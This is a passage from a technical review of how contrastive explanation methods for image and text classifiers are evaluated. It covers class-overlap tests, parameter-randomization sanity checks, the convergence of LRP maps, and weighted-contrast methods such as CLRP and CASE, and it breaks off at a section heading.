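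They applied the measure to five explanation methods and five text classifiers, all built on models older and much smaller than today's language models. The table shows some of their results for film reviews. The last column, from a separate test, gives the average change in a word's score after small edits to the text, so lower is better.

| Method | Contrastivity, TinyBERT (smallest) | Contrastivity, DeBERTa (largest) | Change after small edits, DeBERTa |
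|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Attention visualization | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

For tasks that require contrast, Mersha and colleagues recommend layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's score back through the network one layer at a time. But on the largest model, it was by far the least stable method. An explanation that changes a lot when a word is replaced with a synonym will probably also change when the class is switched, and that second change may not reflect anything about the classes. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the text, had a fairly high contrastivity score and hardly reacted to small edits, so high contrastivity does not have to come with instability.

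Attention visualization shows how much weight the model puts on each word as it processes the text. The model computes these weights before it scores any class, so the visualization should be the same for both classes and the divergence should be 0. The reported scores are low but not 0 (0.04 to 0.18), so something other than the target class presumably differed between the explanations.

### Overlap between the most important pixels

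Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, propose a test that uses only the most important part of each map. For every image they take the model's two likeliest classes, draw a saliency map for each, and keep the 5% of pixels with the highest scores. The agreement is the share of those pixels that the two maps have in common:

$$F = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{k}$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two sets of top pixels and $k$ is the number of pixels in each. On a grid of 100 pixels, each map would keep five. If three of them coincide, the agreement is 60%.

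A method passes if its median agreement is below 50%. Williamson and colleagues check this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the images by how far their agreement is from 50% and tests whether those below 50% outweigh those above it. A p-value under 0.05 counts as a pass. They sampled 1,000 images, kept those the model had classified correctly, and compared six methods on four image classifiers. The six include their own method, also called CASE, which removes the evidence that a class shares with the classes the model most often confuses it with. These are the p-values for models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column repeats the test on DenseNet with maps from a different layer.

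| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, final layer before pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| ScoreCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AblationCAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

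Grad-CAM was nearly perfect on Pope and colleagues' two-class models but passes on only one of the four networks here. A p-value of 1 in a test like this means that the agreement was clearly above 50%, while the 0.87 for Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt is uncertain.

A method can pass this test even if its maps for the two classes overlap far more than they would by chance. If two maps each picked 5% of the pixels at random, they would agree on about 5% of the pixels they picked. A method with a median agreement of 45% would pass, although its maps had nine times as much in common as random ones. In Pope and colleagues' terms, an agreement of 50% is a contrastivity of only 67%. With hundreds of images, even a median of 48% could well give a p-value below 0.0001, so the tiny p-values in the table don't show that the maps were very different. Reporting the median agreement next to the 5% expected by chance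 would be more informative. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly suggest comparing a method with random or naive explanations, since few explanation metrics have an agreed threshold for a good score.

The 50% line also means different things for different mask sizes. When Williamson and colleagues kept the top 10% or 15% of pixels instead of 5%, agreement rose for their own method on every network. Some of this increase is inevitable, because agreement between random maps would rise too, to 10% or 15%.

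For DenseNet, the results depend heavily on the layer the maps come from. All six methods pass with maps from the last convolutional layer, but four of them fail on the same model and images with maps from the normalization layer just before the classifier. With the convolutional layer, all six still passed when Williamson and colleagues retrained the network five times on a smaller dataset.

Williamson and colleagues think the convolutional layer works better because it is selective, with fewer than 20 channels active for a typical class. (A channel is one of the features that a layer computes across the whole image.) However, the last convolutional layer in this network produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that the classifier receives, and the rest come from earlier layers. Maps from that layer therefore leave out nearly all of the evidence that the classifier uses, and they may differ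 between classes for that reason instead.

### Randomizing the model instead of the class

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two related checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that keep the target the same and change the model. The data randomization check compares the model's explanations with those for a copy trained on shuffled labels. The parameter randomization check needs no retraining. The evaluator replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer from the output backward, and draws the saliency map again. If the map for "dog" looks the same as before, it can't have depended on what the network learned about dogs.

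When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Some popular methods failed the test, including guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed much the same even after the layers nearest the output had been randomized. Nauta and colleagues report Adebayo and colleagues' explanation that nobody had noticed because some saliency maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model. The outline of a dog looks like a sensible explanation for "dog", so people may take it for one.

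Randomizing a model's last layer to see whether the explanation changes is similar to comparing explanations for two classes. In most classifiers, all classes share every layer except the last, where each class has its own set of weights. Explaining a different class swaps one set for another, while randomizing the last layer swaps it for random numbers. An explanation method that makes little use of those weights will therefore tend to fail both tests.

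According to Nauta and colleagues, a map that doesn't change when the model's parameters are randomized is not faithful to the model, but passing this check doesn't prove that a map is correct. They recommend randomizing several times, in case two maps look alike by chance.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether the check can rank methods at all, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that it ranked methods differently from tests of faithfulness, and they gave two reasons. First, a noisy map, whose pixels vary at random, has low similarity to any other map, so an uninformative method can score very well. Second, when layers are randomized from the output backward, the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the procedure, and features that were strongly active before remain so. These features are likely to contribute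 a lot to the output even when the layers above them are random, so a faithful map should still highlight many of the same places, and the check would penalize it for doing so.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages each explanation over several slightly altered copies of the input before comparing, which removes some of the noise. The second randomizes the whole network at once and, instead of comparing maps, measures whether the explanation becomes more complex. The reasoning is that a trained network should produce a more orderly map than a random one. This avoids both the similarity measure and the partly randomized network, but it assumes that disorder in the map comes from disorder in the model.

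The criticism about noise also applies to comparisons between classes. A program that ignored the model and highlighted random pixels would easily pass Williamson and colleagues' test, with an agreement of about 5%.

### What a low score means

If explanations for two classes hardly differ, the method may be at fault, or the model may really use the same evidence for both. Suppose that the bank's model just adds up a contribution from each entry in the file, and that for our applicant the contributions to two of the logits are:

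| Entry | Refer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Short residence | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Recent default | 0 | +0.5 |
| Total | 1.6 | 2.1 |

For a model this simple, the contributions are the correct attribution. The two most important entries are the same for both classes, so the top-two agreement is 100%, the worst possible score. Yet the default is a clear reason for the model to refuse rather than refer. A method could score better by leaving out income for one class, but it would then be wrong about that class's logit.

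Each column correctly shows what raised its logit, so the overlap is not a fault in the attribution. It is still a problem for an applicant who wants to know why the model didn't refer them to an officer, because the answer depends on the gap between the two logits.

Williamson and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in real networks. They also tested faithfulness by masking the top 5% of pixels and measuring how far the model's confidence in its prediction fell. On VGG, all four methods that failed the class sensitivity test caused a larger average drop than the two that passed. The drops ranged from 0.102 for Grad-CAM++, which passed, to 0.154 for LayerCAM, which failed. Some of the other differences were not significant, and there was no such pattern on ResNet. Williamson and colleagues' explanation is that when classes share evidence, masking the shared regions can lower the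 model's confidence more than masking the distinctive ones.

Both large reviews cite Pope and colleagues' metric as an example of the property, but Nauta and colleagues classify the property under content, while Dembinsky and colleagues classify it under plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues aren't entirely consistent, since they count input contrastivity as partly a matter of fidelity. If that is right, output contrastivity seems to be partly a matter of fidelity too.

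How contrastivity is classified affects what one should do about a low score. If it is a matter of plausibility, overlap makes an explanation worse for its readers no matter what the model does, and a developer might reasonably choose a method that reduces it. If it is a matter of content, overlap counts against a method only when the model treats the two classes differently. The loan example favors the second view for attributions of a single logit, since the method with the better score would be less accurate there. But an explanation meant to answer "why refuse rather than refer?" should leave out income, because income makes no difference to that choice, and leaving it out makes the explanation both more contrastive and more accurate.

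Evaluators need information about the model from outside the explanation method to find out which situation they are in. With the bank's model, they could raise the income in the file. If the logits for "refer" and "refuse" both fell by the same amount, the overlap would be real. With an image, they could mask the region that both maps highlight and see whether both logits drop, although masking can produce an unnatural image that the model handles oddly.

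Testing many pairs of classes also helps. Williamson and colleagues argue that maps for unrelated classes, such as airplane and barbell, should differ more than maps for a terrier and a poodle. A model may well use the same fur and ears to recognize both dogs, so overlap there is weak evidence against a method. If the overlap is just as high for airplane and barbell, the method is probably at fault, but this isn't certain, because a model trained mostly on pictures of barbells in people's hands might use arms to recognize them.

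## Why some attribution methods draw the same map for every class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) explains why one family of attribution methods produces similar maps for different classes, almost regardless of what the model has learned. The family includes deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and some popular versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

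### Passing relevance backward

LRP treats the target's logit as an amount of relevance to share out. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what they contributed to its value, and so on down to the pixels. Suppose that a neuron has a relevance of 1, and that three neurons below it contributed +3, +1 and −2, for a total of 2. The basic rule, LRP-z, divides each contribution by the total, so the three receive 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The $z^+$ rule drops the negative contribution and divides the others by 4, so they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. In general, if $h_j$ is the value of neuron $j$ in the lower layer and $w_{ij}$ is its weight for neuron $i$ in the upper one, the $z^+$ rule is

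$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{[w_{ij}h_j]^+}{\sum_k [w_{ik}h_k]^+}\,R_i$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers with 0.

Researchers dropped the negative contributions for practical reasons. LRP-z gives noisy maps in deep networks, and *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends the positive-only rule as the more stable choice for GoogLeNet, a fairly deep image classifier.

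The fractions in the formula depend on the image and the model's weights, but not on the target. If we collect the fractions for each layer in a matrix $Z$, the finished map is

$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n v$$

where $v$ contains the target's logit and zeros for all other classes. Choosing another class changes only $v$. Under the $z^+$ rule, none of the matrices has a negative entry.

### The shrinking cone

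Imagine a network with two neurons in every layer and two classes, A and B, in which every layer has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we start with a relevance of 1 for either class, we get:

| Layers passed | Map for class A | Map for class B | Gap in each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
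| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.57247, 0.42753) | (0.57004, 0.42996) | 0.00243 |

The gap shrinks to 0.3 times its previous size with each layer, because each entry of the new map mixes both entries of the old one. If we draw the two maps as arrows, they start 90 degrees apart, and the angle falls to about 33 degrees after one layer, 10 after two and 3 after three. With more neurons there are more arrows, which together form a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix only mixes the existing arrows, so no new arrow can point outside the cone, and the cone narrows.

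Sixt and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let $A_1, A_2, A_3, \ldots$ be non-negative matrices that approach a limit. If no column of the limit is zero and no two of its columns are orthogonal, the product of the matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when no row is nonzero in both; here, that would mean two neurons that draw on none of the same neurons below. The proof also assumes that no matrix in the sequence has a zero column and that the matrices stay bounded.

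In a rank-1 matrix, every column is a multiple of a single vector $c$, so we can write the matrix as $c\gamma^T$. Multiplying it by $v$ gives

$$c\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\,c$$

and $\gamma^T v$ is just a number. The choice of class can therefore make the whole map stronger or weaker, or flip its sign, but it can't move relevance from one pixel to another. Since software usually rescales a map before drawing it, even the difference in strength disappears.

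The theorem is slightly too broad as stated. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) meets its conditions, but however many times we multiply it by itself, its columns stay at least 45 degrees apart. The theorem still applies to the $z^+$ rule, which passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, so each column of its matrices adds up to 1. For matrices like that, the theorem's conditions do make the maps converge.

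The columns converge in a real network only if it has enough layers. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random positive matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, an image classifier. The columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers should take longer, because each of their neurons draws on only a small neighborhood of the image.

Negative entries can prevent the convergence. If the rows of our matrix were (1.5, −0.4) and (−0.5, 1.4), each column would still sum to 1, but the gap between the classes would grow by a factor of 1.9 per layer.

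### Measuring the convergence

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They used 200 images for each result. To find out where the information about the class gets lost, they introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence (CSC). The evaluator replaces the relevance at some layer with random numbers, does this again with different random numbers, and passes both versions back toward the image. At each layer on the way, the evaluator compares the two results, $a$ and $b$:

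$$s_{\cos}(a,b) = \frac{a^T b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means that two maps differ only in scale. In the two-neuron example, the similarity between the maps for A and B is 0 at the start, 0.84 after one layer and 0.99999 after five.

Of the methods that modify backpropagation, all but LRP-z and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99, although a version of LRP that weights negative contributions heavily converged less strongly on VGG-16. That version also drew noisier maps. With the $z^+$ rule, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network, so the problem isn't confined to very deep models.

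When the evaluators switched from the correct class to a random one, the finished maps from the converging methods barely changed. Their SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, was very close to 1, against 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. For one picture, the evaluators also compared the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16, after scaling both to run from 0 to 1. The absolute differences between the two maps added up to 0.000371 (the L1 norm). A model might well use some of the same evidence for cats and dogs, but hardly enough to explain maps this similar.

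DeepLIFT explains how the output for an image differs from the output for a baseline. It keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance, and relevance that passes back through a negative weight switches from one total to the other. The two totals can therefore offset each other, and their difference still depends on the class. Sixt and colleagues also tried a version without this switch, and it converged. Because they changed nothing else, this is good evidence for their explanation.

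A method that avoids convergence can still be inaccurate. Sixt and colleagues cite a test in which the evaluator deletes the pixels a method ranks highest, then retrains the model. Integrated gradients, which doesn't converge, did as badly as guided backpropagation, and both did worse than a random choice of pixels.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already reported that $z^+$ maps for three networks highlighted the same foreground objects regardless of the class. It proposes subtracting one map from another, but Sixt and colleagues say this leaves the convergence in place. They suggest that most people missed the problem because the standard datasets have one labeled object per picture. If a photograph shows only a dog, a map that highlights the dog looks right for "dog", and few users would ask for the map for "cat".

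### Methods that redraw the image

Guided backpropagation and Deconvnet also give nearly the same map for every class, but for a different reason. Both change how the gradient passes back through a ReLU, the function that replaces a neuron's negative values with 0. The table shows what each method passes on.

| Neuron's input | Gradient arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
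|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rank-1 theorem doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, because dropping negative gradients is not the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image for every class.

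A random filter responds to an image patch only if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the patch, so the average of all the filters that respond looks like the patch. The map adds up these filters, each multiplied by its weight for the class. The plain gradient keeps both positive and negative class weights, which cancel out on average and leave only noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive ones, so the patch remains visible. It is equally visible for all classes because the weights for every class come from the same distribution.

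This works best when each filter covers a small patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that recovering the image with an error under 0.1 takes at most about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels. In their experiments, a network with 64 convolutional filters gave a clearer picture than one with 70,000 neurons that each took the whole image as input. Deconvnet produced noise in the simple network but behaved much like guided backpropagation once they added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area.

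A trained network recovers only part of the image, because its filters respond to features such as edges and ignore plain patches. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images, and on average the plain gradient's maps differed far more between classes than those of the other two methods. Some of that difference may be noise, but another of their tests gives stronger evidence. They used an adversarial attack to make VGG-16 label a photograph of a panda "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the other two maps stayed almost the same. This is what we would expect if those two methods copy the image, because the attack barely changed it.

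### Replies from the developers of LRP

LRP's developers accept that the $z^+$ rule does badly when applied to every layer. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) called such maps "not, or hardly class discriminative" and recommended a composite method. This method uses LRP-z or a close variant in the dense layers near the output, where every neuron takes input from the whole layer below, and $z^+$ or a similar rule in the convolutional layers.

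They measured how much of a map's positive relevance fell inside a box around an object of the target class:

| Method | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Equal relevance for all pixels | 32% | 55% |
| LRP-z in all layers | 48% | 63% |
| $z^+$ in all layers | 40% | 70% |
| Composite with $z^+$ | 54% | 69% |

The composite method was clearly better than $z^+$ alone on Pascal VOC, where photographs often show objects of several classes. On ImageNet, where each picture has one labeled class, it made no overall difference, though it did help with small objects. The Pascal VOC and ImageNet results come from different networks, so the number of classes per picture may not be the only reason they differ.

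Sixt and colleagues agree that composite maps change with the class on VGG-16, but they found that the convergence resumes once the relevance reaches the convolutional layers. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) give the example of a network whose last convolutional layer divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid. Changing the class can brighten or dim each of the 64 squares, but the details inside a square stay the same. That may be enough to tell a dog on the left from a cat on the right, but it wouldn't show which details of a dog's face led the model to classify it as a bull mastiff rather than a boxer. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the composite method didn't prevent the convergence across the whole image.

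Another defense relies on tests with a known correct answer. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) compared ten methods on questions about computer-generated scenes, where the evaluator knows which objects matter. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Arras and her coauthors claimed that their maps didn't suffer from the convergence problem. When Sixt and Landgraf repeated the work, the $z^+$ maps for a correct and an incorrect answer looked the same. Both sides could be right about their own results, because a map that highlights the object the question is about would do well on the benchmark even if it were identical for every answer.

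Much the same applies to the faithfulness tests that Binder and colleagues compared with randomization checks. They blurred the 30 regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. This shows that the maps usefully find regions the model depends on. But if a picture has one main object, a method can find it without responding to the class. Binder and colleagues also accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations.

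LRP's supporters have also pointed to deep Taylor decomposition as its theoretical basis. The decomposition approximates each layer around a reference value called a root point, which the user has some freedom to choose. Sixt and Landgraf proved that if the root points stay constant for small changes in the input, the result is essentially the gradient multiplied by the input. If the root points can vary, the user can choose them to justify any explanation. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer the $z^+$ rule.

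### Vision transformers and current methods

Vision transformers, now a dominant type of image model, cut an image into patches and use attention weights to determine how much each patch draws on the others. These weights are never negative. Attention rollout, described in *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), multiplies the attention matrices of all layers. The product is another chain of non-negative matrices, and as with attention visualization for text, the result doesn't depend on the target.

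Some methods for transformers still drop negative contributions. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) does so but combines the relevance with gradients of the target's logit, and *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) also filters out negative values. The gradients bring the target into every layer, so the matrices change with the class, and two classes can end up with different maps even if each chain converges.

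Newer methods tend to keep the signs of contributions. *HiLRP* (2026) distributes relevance in proportion to both positive and negative contributions, so the theorem doesn't cover its matrices. But this doesn't guarantee different maps, since Sixt and colleagues found that a common version of LRP converged despite having some negative entries in its matrices. In a stability test, *HiLRP*'s maps stayed consistent when the image shifted, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. However, a map that was the same for every class could also pass that test.

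Similar maps can also have a cause outside the chain. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applied LRP to a vision transformer to find out which training examples had influenced an output and why. When the model represented examples similarly, LRP started from nearly the same vector for each and so produced nearly the same map. Comparing the starting vectors as well as the maps would distinguish this cause from convergence.

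The original problem remains relevant for convolutional networks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that a close relative of LRP-z works well for language models, but that rules favoring positive contributions suit convolutional layers better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes mixing rules by layer as more faithful than using any single one. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, still covers guided backpropagation and Deconvnet, and gives their relatively high-resolution heat maps as their main strength. However, a method that largely redraws the input would produce sharp maps even if it explained nothing about the class.

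## Explanation methods built on a contrast

When two classes get nearly the same map, one remedy is to subtract one map from the other. Many contrastive methods do some version of this, differing mainly in what they subtract and how much. Others search for a change to the input that would have produced a different output.

### Subtracting the relevance of other classes

Contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation (CLRP) comes from *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, by Gu, Yang and Tresp. To explain why a model labeled a photograph "zebra", the method first draws an ordinary LRP map, $R$. It then draws a second map, $R_{\text{dual}}$, for an imaginary class "non-zebra", and computes

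$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

for every pixel. Gu and his coauthors give two ways to build the imaginary class. CLRP1 divides the zebra logit equally among all the other classes and passes it backward from there. CLRP2 starts from zebra again but reverses the sign of every weight leading into that class. Under the $z^+$ rule, the ordinary map then starts from the neurons that raised the zebra logit, and the second map from those that lowered it.

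For photographs containing both a zebra and an elephant, ordinary LRP on VGG-16 highlighted both animals whichever class it was explaining. Both versions of CLRP highlighted only the animal that matched the class.

But subtraction can make a very small difference look large. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the maps for classes A and B after five layers were (0.57247, 0.42753) and (0.57004, 0.42996). Subtracting them and dropping negative values leaves (0.00243, 0) for A and (0, 0.00243) for B. When rescaled for display, these maps look like complete opposites, although the originals differed by less than 1%. If the chain were long enough for the maps to agree to within rounding error, subtraction would leave only that error. The zebra maps suggest that in VGG-16 the difference still contained real information about where each animal was.

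Gu and colleagues also ran a masking test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They covered a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around the highest-scoring point of each map and measured how far the model's output for the correct class fell:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |
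| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

CLRP did better than LRP on both networks, though not by much on VGG-16. But guided backpropagation had the best result on VGG-16 even though its maps hardly depend on the class, so a good score here doesn't show that a method distinguishes between classes.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that CLRP still gives similar explanations for similar classes. CLRP1 treats all the other classes alike, so with a thousand classes, the runner-up has hardly any influence on what CLRP1 subtracts.

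### Weighting the other classes by probability

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, a 2022 paper, address this by subtracting more of the classes that the model considered likely. If $\phi^t$ is the ordinary attribution for the logit of class $t$, their weighted contrast is

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ are the probabilities of the other classes, scaled so they add to 1. Suppose the bank's model gives refuse a probability of 0.6, refer 0.3 and approve 0.1. To explain the refusal, we divide 0.3 and 0.1 by their sum, 0.4, which gives weights of 0.75 for refer and 0.25 for approve.

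The same formula results from explaining the probability instead of the logit. If we raise the logit of class $t$ slightly, its probability rises at a rate of $p_t(1-p_t)$. If we raise the logit of another class $s$, the probability of $t$ falls at a rate of $p_t p_s$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $p_t$ is therefore

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla z_t - \sum_{s\neq t} p_t p_s \nabla z_s = p_t(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\nabla z_s\Big]$$

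The expression in square brackets is the weighted contrast of the logit gradients. The factor in front, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the refusal, is the same for every part of the input, so it disappears when software rescales the map. The result also holds for gradient × input, and for Grad-CAM without its last step of dropping negative values. One backward pass from the probability is therefore enough, and there is no need to compute a separate map for each class.

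It also means that a logit and a probability can have different explanations. Suppose that the bank's model adds up these contributions, which produce roughly the probabilities above:

| Entry | Refuse | Refer | Approve | Refuse, weighted contrast | Refuse rather than approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Short residence | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Recent default | 0.7 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.725 | 0.8 |
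| Total | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.975 | 1.8 |

Short residence adds 0.6 to the logit for refuse, so an ordinary attribution would list it as a reason for the refusal. But it also adds 0.6 to the other two logits, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Wang and Wang use a similar example to argue that single-logit attributions explain classifications poorly. They complain that researchers rarely specify whether they are explaining logits or probabilities, and that popular software often explains logits even with methods designed for probabilities.

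The last two columns differ because the weighted contrast compares refusal with a blend of the alternatives, here three-quarters referral, rather than with a single foil. An applicant who asks why the bank didn't approve the loan would hear mainly about the default, even though income contributes more to the gap between refuse and approve. When the question has a definite foil, it is better to subtract that class alone.

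Wang and Wang compared their weights with two simpler schemes. Subtracting the plain average of the other classes had almost no effect on a dataset of 200 bird species, because the maps for the 199 other classes largely canceled out. Subtracting only the most likely other class leaves out the rest, so the result may not show that a bird's head, for example, is stronger evidence for the third most likely species than for the most likely one.

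Prabhushankar and colleagues drew maps for questions such as "why a bull mastiff rather than a boxer?" by replacing the logit's gradient in Grad-CAM with the gradient of a loss. This is the loss the model would incur if "boxer" were the correct label, $-\log p_{\text{boxer}}$. By the algebra above, its gradient is the weighted contrast for boxer multiplied by $-(1-p_{\text{boxer}})$. The map therefore shows what counts against boxer compared with the other classes with high predicted probability. When the model is confident in its prediction, the comparison is almost entirely with bull mastiff.

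### Reproducing the weighted contrast

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments. For one of them, they took photographs of birds for which the second-likeliest species had a probability above 0.1 and drew a Grad-CAM map for each of the top two species. They then blurred each photograph except where the map was positive, or except where it was negative, and measured the relative probability of the species, meaning its share of the two species' combined probability. The averages were:

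| Species explained | Original photograph | Positive regions kept, ordinary map | Positive regions kept, weighted map | Negative regions kept, ordinary map | Negative regions kept, weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second-likeliest | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping only the positive regions for the second species raised its relative probability from 0.288 to 0.461 with the ordinary map and to 0.759 with the weighted one. Keeping only the negative regions, the supposed evidence against the species, should lower that probability. It fell to 0.199 with the weighted map but rose to 0.402 with the ordinary one. Wang and Wang's own figures for the positive regions were similar, at 0.406 with the ordinary map and 0.776 with the weighted one.

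Eriksson and colleagues nevertheless call the results "very expected". The weighted map shows how to change a probability, and the test measures that change. Wang and Wang also nudged every pixel in the direction indicated by each map. The ordinary map raised the logit most and the weighted map raised the probability most, but this too is expected, since it is nearly true by definition. The blurring test is better evidence because a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, and could easily have failed to predict the effect of blurring half a photograph.

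The advantage mostly disappears when one class dominates. For photographs in which the second species had a probability below 0.1, the first had an average relative probability of 0.985. Keeping its positive regions left the average at 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the weighted one. The average had little room to rise, but Eriksson and colleagues also saw no difference between the two maps in such cases. They point out that this is a drawback when a model is confidently wrong, since a developer would then want to compare its answer with the correct one.

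For a vision transformer, most Grad-CAM maps made no sense, contrastive or not. A gradient-based version of attention rollout worked better. In an image of a dish for which the model gave pad thai and rice as likely classes, it highlighted the noodles for the first class and the rice for the second. The weighted version of these maps was more detailed.

### Removing what commonly confused classes share

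Williamson and colleagues' method, CASE, chooses its foils from the model's past mistakes. A confusion matrix records how often the model gives each wrong label to pictures of each class. For a tiger shark, the three commonest errors might include the great white shark. CASE calculates the gradient of the target's logit, $\gamma_u$, and the average gradient for the three confused classes, $\bar\gamma$, both at a late layer of the network. It then removes from the first whatever points in the direction of the second:

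$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. To draw the map, CASE multiplies the result by the layer's activations and drops negative values.

This is a projection, and it can remove more than a subtraction would. Suppose a layer has two features, with $\gamma_u = (3, 1)$ and $\bar\gamma = (1, 1)$. Subtracting gives (2, 0), which correctly assigns zero to the second feature because it helps both sides equally. The projection multiplies $\bar\gamma$ by 2 before subtracting it and gives (1, −1). The second feature now seems to count against the target, although it makes no difference to the gap between the logits. The projected map shows what is unusual about the target's gradient, which isn't quite the same as what determines the model's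 choice.

Williamson and colleagues wanted the maps to be more specific to the class without becoming less faithful. In their masking test, the average fall in the model's confidence with CASE was as follows:

| Network | Fall with CASE | Significantly lower | Significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.205 | AblationCAM (0.170), LayerCAM (0.169) | None |
| DenseNet | 0.116 | None | None |
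| ResNet | 0.141 | None | None |
| VGG | 0.132 | Grad-CAM++ (0.102) | LayerCAM (0.154), ScoreCAM (0.147) |

The paper's discussion lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but its figures show that CASE beat Grad-CAM++. Overall, CASE's faithfulness was about average. Williamson and colleagues recommend CASE for explaining what separates two plausible classes, and suggest that other methods may be better for finding the regions that matter most to the model's confidence.

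Using one, five or ten confused classes instead of three made little difference. The paper does not compare CASE with CLRP or other contrastive methods, so it isn't known whether the projection works better than plain subtraction.

### Contrasting with other inputs

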